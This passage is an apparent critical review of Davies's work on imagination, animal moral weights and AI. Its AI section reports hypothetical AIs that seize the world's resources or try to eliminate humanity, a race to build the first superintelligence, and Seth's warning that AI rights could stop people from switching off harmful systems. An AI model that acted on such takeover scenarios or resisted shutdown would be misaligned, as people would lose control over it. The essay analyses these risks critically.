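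Michaelian considers whether a patient who has lived in an institution for years, and says he is going to work tomorrow, may be saying something false in the other sense. His statement looks like ordinary thinking about the future but comes from an unreliable process. But an unreliable process is one that tends to produce false results, so the original problem remains.

In his reply, Davies addresses the false-bottom sense by looking for cases in which people mistake perception for imagination. A person who knows that he is paranoid might dismiss a real dirty look as his imagination. Someone who practises recognising dreams may suspect, while awake, that she is dreaming. These cases show that the mistake is possible, but they don't explain what it means to mis-imagine the future. A simpler answer might be enough for the book's practical purposes. If a holiday turns out to be less enjoyable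 than someone imagined, we can call the imagining inaccurate without deciding whether the outcome was fixed beforehand.

In *Book Symposium* (Stuart and Davies), the philosopher Mike Stuart objects that Davies defines imagination too broadly. If imagination covers any idea that comes at least partly from memory and belief, it includes all remembering and much of perception, and becomes "almost synonymous with thinking". The definition also fails to distinguish imagining something from merely supposing it. Davies himself wonders in the book whether a clear boundary is possible. The objection to the definition seems right to me, but it barely affects the chapters on mental imagery, which have a narrower subject.

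Stuart also questions the limits Davies places on imagination. Davies says that we can picture a chair but not furniture in general. Stuart answers that a chair can stand for furniture if the person intends it to. Davies agrees, but says that attaching the meaning is a further step that can fail. He once pictured a friend, Liz, dancing with an iPod to remind himself to listen to an MP3 she had sent. Later he remembered the picture but not what it was for. He accepts that he should have called the inability to picture furniture in general a limit on imagery rather than on imagination.

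Davies had claimed that we can imagine only recombinations of what we have experienced. Stuart points out that we can easily imagine roads on top of cars. Davies replies that we have seen roads, cars and one thing on top of another, but admits that he could describe any imagining this way after the fact, so the claim may be unfalsifiable. To test it, researchers would need to predict what a person with certain experiences could not imagine.

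### Doing good, and what an animal counts for

Davies's third popular book, *Being the Person Your Dog Thinks You Are* (2021), is about self-improvement and what people can learn from research about doing good. People can use evidence to compare how much different actions help, but they first have to decide what counts as help, which evidence can't settle. This difficulty is especially clear when choosing between helping people and helping animals.

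Davies describes himself on his homepage as an effective altruist, part of a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many people in the movement want to compare very different ways of helping, which requires some estimate of how much an animal's suffering matters. In *Moral Weights of Animals, Considering Viewpoint Uncertainty* (2022), Bruns and Davies propose a way to estimate this without first deciding which moral theory is right. They treat disagreement among scholars as uncertainty and give each view a probability.

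They start with how much an animal suffers compared with a human in the same situation:

- Animals feel nothing (3%). The multiplier is 0.
- Animals suffer less than humans (62%). The multiplier comes from one of five brain measures, such as the number of neurons.
- Animals that feel anything suffer as much as humans (30%). The multiplier is 1.
- Animals can suffer more, because they have no complex thoughts to dilute the pain (5%). The multiplier is anywhere from 1/3 to 4. Bruns and Davies call this the Tinker Bell theory, after the fairy in *Peter Pan* who has room for only one feeling at a time.

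A second set of views concerns how much equal suffering matters. Bruns and Davies give 10% to the view that animal suffering doesn't matter in itself, 60% to the view that it matters as much as human suffering, and 30% to the view that it matters less. An animal's moral weight is the suffering multiplier times the value multiplier. On one measure of brain size relative to the size expected for the body, a cow scores 0.58 and a human 7.6. The cow would then suffer about 0.076 times as much as a human, and if equal suffering matters equally, its moral weight would also be about 0.076.

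A computer program repeated this calculation 10,000 times for each animal, picking the theories at random according to their probabilities. The results, on a scale where a human is 1, were:

| Animal | Median | Middle 20% of results | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Cow | 0.06 | 0.009 to 0.08 | 0.0006 | 0.3 |
| Pig | 0.01 | 0.0009 to 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
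| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.00009 to 0.003 | 0.00006 | 0.3 |
| Salmon | 0.0005 | 0.00006 to 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.3 |
| Cricket | 0.000003 | 0.00000001 to 0.000006 | 0.0000002 | 0.3 |

One human counts for as much as 500 chickens by the median, but only about three by the arithmetic mean. Bruns and Davies advise against the arithmetic mean because a few theories dominate it, though a utilitarian who wants to do the most good on average would normally use it. The geometric mean can't handle zeros, so Bruns and Davies replaced each zero with 10⁻¹⁶. About 13% of the runs give zero, so choosing 10⁻⁸ instead would have made every geometric mean roughly ten times larger.

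Bruns and Davies consider the spread of results more important than any of these averages. For every animal except the elephant, the 90% interval runs from roughly zero to one. This follows almost directly from the probabilities they chose, because 13% of runs give zero and another 18% combine equal suffering with equal value and so give exactly one, whatever the animal.

Bruns and Davies acknowledge that those probabilities are guesses based on a general reading of the literature. They present the paper mainly as a demonstration of a method and call for a survey of experts to get better numbers. The journal printed reviewers' comments with the article, and several reviewers objected to the guesses. One said the estimates were "seemingly pulled out of thin air". Another pointed out that the program picks the two kinds of theory independently, although someone who thinks animals don't matter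 is unlikely to believe that they suffer more than we do.

Bruns and Davies answer that a rough number is better than none until a survey exists. That is doubtful if people use the number to make decisions. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, which describes a separate project, considers what would follow if chickens could suffer around 30% as much as humans. That figure is 150 times the median weight in the table, though it covers only the capacity to suffer. With a gap that large, the choice of method could decide whether a charity helps chickens or people.

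### Nautilus and *Minding the Brain*

Davies has written for the magazine Nautilus for more than a decade. Its 2013 piece *Ingenious* introduced a video interview with him alongside his essay "Explaining the Unexplainable". His recent articles are usually narrower than his books and often report a single new study. In 2025, for example, he wrote about a study of almost a million people in several countries, who said they were motivated more by helping others than by things like reputation. Other articles cover why some people look like their dogs, how the mind picks an example when asked for a zoo animal, and whether thinking about God makes Christians take more risks. An article about one study is easier to check than a theory that draws on hundreds, but one new study is also weaker evidence. The study of motives is also limited because people may not know or admit why they do good.

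He also co-hosts the podcast *Minding the Brain* with the neuroscientist Kim Hellemans. Usually one of them interviews a guest, or they interview each other, and in some episodes they answer listeners' questions. Guests have included the psychologist Daniel Schacter on errors of memory and Gordon Pennycook on why people believe fake news. Other episodes cover eating disorders, babies' understanding of numbers, and AI. On his homepage, Davies calls the podcast award-winning. It reached episode 64 in August 2023 and episode 94 in October 2025, a rate of slightly more than one episode a month. Many recent episodes are available as videos.

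## Arguments about AI consciousness and AI risk

Davies's writing on AI deals mainly with whether AI could harm people and whether people could harm AI. His news archive for October 2016 lists a CBC Radio appearance about whether robots will ever be able to suffer, followed within a few days by an article in Nature about whether AI has to be conscious to be dangerous. Consciousness, or subjective experience, is central to whether AI can suffer, but Davies thinks it matters much less to whether AI is dangerous.

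### Dangerous without being conscious

In the Nature article "Program good ethics into artificial intelligence", Davies responds to the fear that software will one day "wake up" and put its own desires ahead of ours. Headlines had attributed this fear to Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, but Davies points out that neither man mentioned consciousness in his warnings. He thinks the idea comes mostly from journalists and the public. People associate complicated plans with conscious thought, so they find it hard to imagine a machine taking over the world without being conscious.

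His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Something can be dangerous without being conscious. Viruses have neither consciousness nor intelligence.
2. Nobody knows whether complex thought requires consciousness. People perceive scenes and construct sentences unconsciously, and a computer might do much more that way.
3. A very intelligent AI with badly chosen goals would be dangerous whether or not it was conscious. Davies takes examples from the book *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford researcher Nick Bostrom. An AI whose only goal is to make paper clips might seize the world's resources to make more of them, and one calculating the digits of pi might use up the Earth's matter as computing hardware.
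4. Preventing AI from becoming conscious therefore wouldn't make it safe. Researchers should put more effort into its goals, values and ethical codes.

The virus example supports this argument less well than the paper-clip example. Nobody doubts that a disease can kill people without being conscious, but the fear is about machines that make plans, which viruses don't. The paper-clip maker does plan, but it is hypothetical, and the example assumes that a machine could plan that well without consciousness. Davies concedes that general AI might be impossible without consciousness. If so, preventing consciousness would also prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain.

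Davies also suggests that a conscious AI might be safer. Affective empathy, which makes people feel what they perceive someone else to be feeling, helps restrain them from immoral behaviour. An AI that felt something when people suffered might care about them more. Consciousness could therefore affect how dangerous an AI is, even if an AI can be dangerous without it.

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) reaches much the same conclusion. He treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions and argues that the risk of extinction rises with intelligence. If a magic wand made an existing AI conscious without making it smarter, he says, the result would be about as intelligent as a cockroach, a mouse or perhaps a parrot, and hardly a threat to humanity. That comparison badly underestimates today's AI, which can write working software. The effect of making a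 weak system conscious also tells us little about the risk of making a strong one conscious.

VanRullen quotes a better argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If someone analyses a program and finds that running it will destroy humanity, learning that the program will also be conscious wouldn't change the prediction. This is convincing when someone can work out what a program will do from its code. But nobody can fully do that for today's neural networks, so knowing whether a system feels anything might be useful evidence about how it will behave.

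VanRullen allows two exceptions, which Davies also concedes. Consciousness might bring empathy, or advanced intelligence might require consciousness. VanRullen adds that empathy towards humans might also take something like a human body or an ability to model other minds. Even an AI that cares about others can be dangerous. One of the dangerous AIs in Davies's article aims to decrease suffering, and tries to eliminate humanity for the good of other life on Earth. Whether an AI is conscious is therefore a poor test of whether it is safe.

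### The race to be first

Davies argues that the first superintelligent AI may be the only one we ever make. Once it exists, it could improve itself and start changing the world according to its own values, and people would struggle to control it. As a precaution, he suggests funding a project to make sure the first one is friendly, "beating any malicious AI to the finish line".

This would work only if whoever came first gained a lead nobody else could close. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are now competing to build more capable AI. If several reached superintelligence at about the same time, one friendly system might not be enough protection. A new project would also have to move faster than these companies, leaving it less time to get the ethics right. It would need to know how to make an AI friendly, too, and VanRullen says there is still no widely applicable and successful technique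 for alignment, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour match human intentions and values. Davies doesn't promise success, saying only that with enough funding and ethics-minded researchers "we might get lucky".

His more recent work assumes that more groups are competing. In *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts* (2025), Roy-Stang and Davies point out that many groups are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that exceeds the average human in nearly all domains. Each group might have a low chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is much higher. For example, if ten groups each had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40%. They also warn policymakers against focusing on one company when they need safeguards for all existing and future ones. That advice suits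 the present situation better than a plan to build AGI first.

Davies has continued to discuss extreme risks on his podcast. Carleton University's *Minding the Brain on AI and Existential Risk* (2024) announces his interview with Darren McKee about McKee's book on the threat advanced AI may pose to civilisation. In an interview a month earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Darren McKee on Uncontrollable Superintelligence* (2023), McKee discussed a "virus analogy" for AI goals and the need to plan for more than one scenario.

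Davies has also given many talks on the more immediate danger that programs like ChatGPT pose to teaching students how to think. But in a 2023 Nautilus article, he wrote that chatbots could help people stay calm when they discuss politics.

### How far behind the brain?

Davies's *Nautilus* article "Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power" (2021) has aged badly. In it, he describes a study in which David Beniaguev and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem used equations for the behaviour of neurons to calculate how a neuron would respond to thousands of random inputs. They then trained artificial neural networks to produce the same outputs.

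The simplest kind of neuron adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold. An artificial neural network could imitate it with a single unit between input and output. Imitating a pyramidal neuron from the cerebral cortex took seven layers of 128 units each, partly because the neuron combines inputs over tens of milliseconds and its branches also do some processing.

Davies concluded that many neurons might each be more like a whole deep network, in which case simulating a brain at the biological level would take an enormous amount of computing. He called this bad news for scientists like himself who model minds on computers, although the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the equations.

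This finding is about copying neurons, and an AI doesn't have to copy neurons to do what people do. Open Philanthropy consulted more than 30 experts and estimated that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. Since 2021, developers have made AI much better at most benchmarks by using more data, more computing power and improved designs, without simulating a brain, so Davies's article can't be used to judge how capable AI is now.

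### Biases about AI

In a 2025 paper on bad predictions about AI, Davies and Zoé Roy-Stang review cognitive biases, which are systematic distortions in how people judge or represent reality, and consider how these biases might affect the public, AI developers and policymakers. The paper began as Roy-Stang's undergraduate research project, according to Carleton University.

Researchers have named more than 200 biases in human behaviour, often giving the same one several names, and have no agreed way to classify them. Roy-Stang and Davies started from papers on project management and change management, a list by an organisation called the Decision Lab, and earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky on biases about catastrophic risks. They picked the biases that seemed relevant to AI safety, reviewed the research on them, and dropped those with less convincing evidence or no good AI example. This is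 a sensible way to collect ideas, but it can't show which biases do the most damage, and other researchers might have picked different ones.

They sort the remedies into four kinds:

- Broadcast: governments and charities present information in ways that reduce their audience's bias.
- Personal communication: individuals allow for the biases of the people they are talking to.
- Information consumer: people correct their own thinking as they take in information.
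- Information system: organisations build corrections into how they make decisions. For instance, a report could list the policy options in a different random order for each board member.

The paper concentrates on the information consumer and information system remedies.

The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind easily. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overestimate the danger of AI, and so may someone who keeps seeing headlines about doom, because repetition makes a claim seem truer. The same tendency can also make the danger seem smaller, because no one can remember an event that wiped out humanity and because a company can repeat that its products are safe until people believe it. Roy-Stang and Davies recommend listing many possible risks before choosing which to work on, which an organisation could require its developers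 to do. They also cite research by Pennycook and colleagues suggesting that people judge information more accurately after being reminded to consider whether it is true.

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and a safety test flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous systems and 99 safe ones, so a flagged system would have only about an 8% chance of being dangerous. Someone who ignored the base rate might think the chance was 90%.

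This error, too, can make the risk look too large or too small. Roy-Stang and Davies give the example of people who predict whether an AI project will succeed without considering how often similar projects do. If most attempts to make a certain kind of AI safe had failed, ignoring that record would make the risk look too small. Remedies include graphs of the probabilities and tools that let people draw random samples, and both have improved judgements in experiments. They would help less with superintelligence, because nobody has built one and people can reasonably disagree about which past projects are similar.

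Most of the paper's predictions about AI are untested, and Roy-Stang and Davies suggest experiments for many of them. In one, people would recall the first and last times they heard about advanced AI, and some occasions in between, and rate how positive each was. If the first and last ratings best predicted their present views, that would suggest the order of information matters. But people who now fear AI may remember their first impression as more negative than it was. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving people the same information in different orders.

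The proposed test of the conjunction fallacy is better because it has a right answer. People commit this fallacy when they judge two things together more likely than one of them alone. In a well-known experiment, 85% of participants thought that a woman named Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A later replication found an error rate of 58%, which fell to 33% with mild incentives and to 17% when participants could consult two others. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest asking people how likely they think it is that "AGI will be created by Meta this century" and that "AGI will be created this century". Anyone who rates the statement about Meta as more likely has made a mistake, whatever the truth about AI. Most judgements of AI risk have no agreed right answer, so researchers can show that a film or a headline changed someone's opinion without knowing whether it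 became more accurate.

### Could people harm AI?

Davies first approached the ethics of consciousness through animals. In *The Moral Importance of Understanding Consciousness* (Nautilus, 2017), he distinguishes detecting damage from feeling pain. Someone who watches a heavy object fall on their anaesthetised arm knows the arm has been harmed but doesn't feel the usual pain. A fish that reacts to injury might be feeling pain or only detecting damage.

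Anatomy doesn't settle which animals feel pain. In humans, and presumably all mammals, a region called the anterior cingulate cortex seems important for feeling pain. Shrimp don't have one, but that doesn't prove they feel no pain, since birds appear to use a different brain area for the same function. Ethics boards still have to decide which animal experiments need approval. At Davies's university, experiments on fruit flies don't.

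He argues that a better understanding of consciousness could stop some research, if a fly, a lobster or "a simulation of a person in a computer program" turned out to suffer more than the experiment was worth. It could also reassure researchers that other experiments are justified. He mentions the simulated person only in passing, but Conscious Entities (2017), a blog about consciousness, responded to the article by calling the question of how to treat robots more urgently practical by the day.

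Davies's opinion essay *We Shouldn’t Try to Make Conscious Software—Until We Should*, published in Scientific American in May 2022, begins with how little anyone knows about consciousness. We can detect X-rays, which we can't see, because we have a theory of electromagnetism that we trust, but we have no such theory of consciousness. In a survey of consciousness scholars, just 58% found the most popular theory promising, and the three most popular theories differ on whether, or under what conditions, a computer could be conscious. Every way of measuring consciousness in a machine or an animal depends on some theory of it. Computers might therefore never be conscious, might be one day, or might be already.

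Most ethicists think that the ability to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences is a key reason for giving something moral consideration. This is why it is wrong to kick a dog but not a chair. Davies says that if software had such experiences, we would have to consider its preferences before putting it to work.

It is less clear what we would owe these obligations to. Davies distinguishes the hardware, the code and the instance, which is a single run of the code. If the instance is conscious, we might have to keep it running forever. Programmers run software many times to find its faults, so developing a conscious program could create a huge number of instances that we might have to keep running. He concludes that we probably shouldn't make conscious machines if we can help it.

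The worry about development holds only if stopping an instance is like killing it. But a programmer can often save a program's state and resume it later, which seems more like putting someone to sleep. The argument about miserable work doesn't have this weakness, because suffering matters even if it is brief.

### Very happy machines

At the end of the essay, Davies reverses his conclusion. If machines could be happy, they might eventually produce happiness more efficiently than living things. He imagines a small computer that is happier than a euphoric person and uses no more energy than a light bulb. He says that, according to some ethical positions, the best thing humanity could then do is create as much of this happiness as possible. Future people might try to turn all the matter they could reach into machines that produce welfare perhaps 10,000 times more efficiently than any living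 creature.

This conclusion follows only if creating a new happy being is as good as making an existing one happier, and if happiness counts equally wherever it occurs. Many people reject at least one of these premises. Davies presents the conclusion as an implication of some ethical views, and calls this future strange.

This scenario also closely resembles the disaster in his Nature article, where an AI uses up the Earth's matter to calculate pi. The main difference is that happiness, unlike more digits of pi, is worth having, so it is essential to know whether the machines are really happy. If they felt nothing, the result would be as worthless as the extra digits.

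It would also be unsafe to act on a small chance that the machines are conscious. If they could produce welfare 10,000 times as efficiently as living creatures, even a 1% chance of consciousness would give them 100 times the expected welfare for the same resources. In their paper on animals, Bruns and Davies advised against relying on this kind of average. The phrase "until we should" in Davies's title makes most sense if a well-supported theory of consciousness has to come first.

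### Does consciousness require life?

A possible objection is that no program could ever be happy, because consciousness depends on being alive. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says he thinks consciousness is more likely to depend on life than on computation. The same software can run on different computers, but he argues that what a brain does can't be separated from what it is made of. Neurons constantly maintain and regenerate themselves, and some apparently fire to clear waste products. A perfect silicon replacement for such a neuron would need a metabolism. A living brain also has to keep working continuously to stay alive, whereas an algorithm is the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart.

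Seth's examples are good evidence that a brain is more than a computer made of cells. The networks in the Hebrew University study aren't evidence against this, since they reproduced the output of equations and not everything a living neuron does. But it is harder to show that the features computers lack are the ones that produce experience. Clearing waste might keep a neuron alive but add nothing to what a person feels. Seth says only that the computational view may be wrong.

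If he is right, the case for happy machines fails, at least for ordinary digital computers, and so does the argument that we have duties to conscious software. Davies allows for this in his essay, since one of his three possibilities is that computers will never be conscious.

Seth also warns that if people give AI systems rights, they may be unable to turn the systems off, even when the systems act against human interests. A duty to keep every conscious instance running would have the same effect. Anyone deciding whether an AI has rights would therefore also have to consider whether it is dangerous.

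In September 2025, Kim Hellemans interviewed Davies about these subjects on their podcast. The questions in *AI Rights* (Davies and Hellemans, 2025) included whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are sentient and why anyone should worry about AI rights. VanRullen thinks today's models are probably not conscious, for a different reason from Seth's. The models learn words mainly from other words and lack the links to sight, touch and action that he believes experience requires. He calls the idea that experience requires these links a reasonable but unproven assumption.

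Davies has since turned to how people treat AI that seems conscious. A more recent episode of *Minding the Brain*, listed on Play Podcasts, is about why people increasingly use chatbots for therapy and romance. According to Carleton University, Davies and Mary Kelly, who is also on the Carleton faculty, discussed on a panel whether a social connection with an AI can be genuine and, if not, what is missing. People can become attached to a chatbot whether or not it feels anything, so these relationships could change what people expect from each other long before anyone has a reliable test for consciousness.
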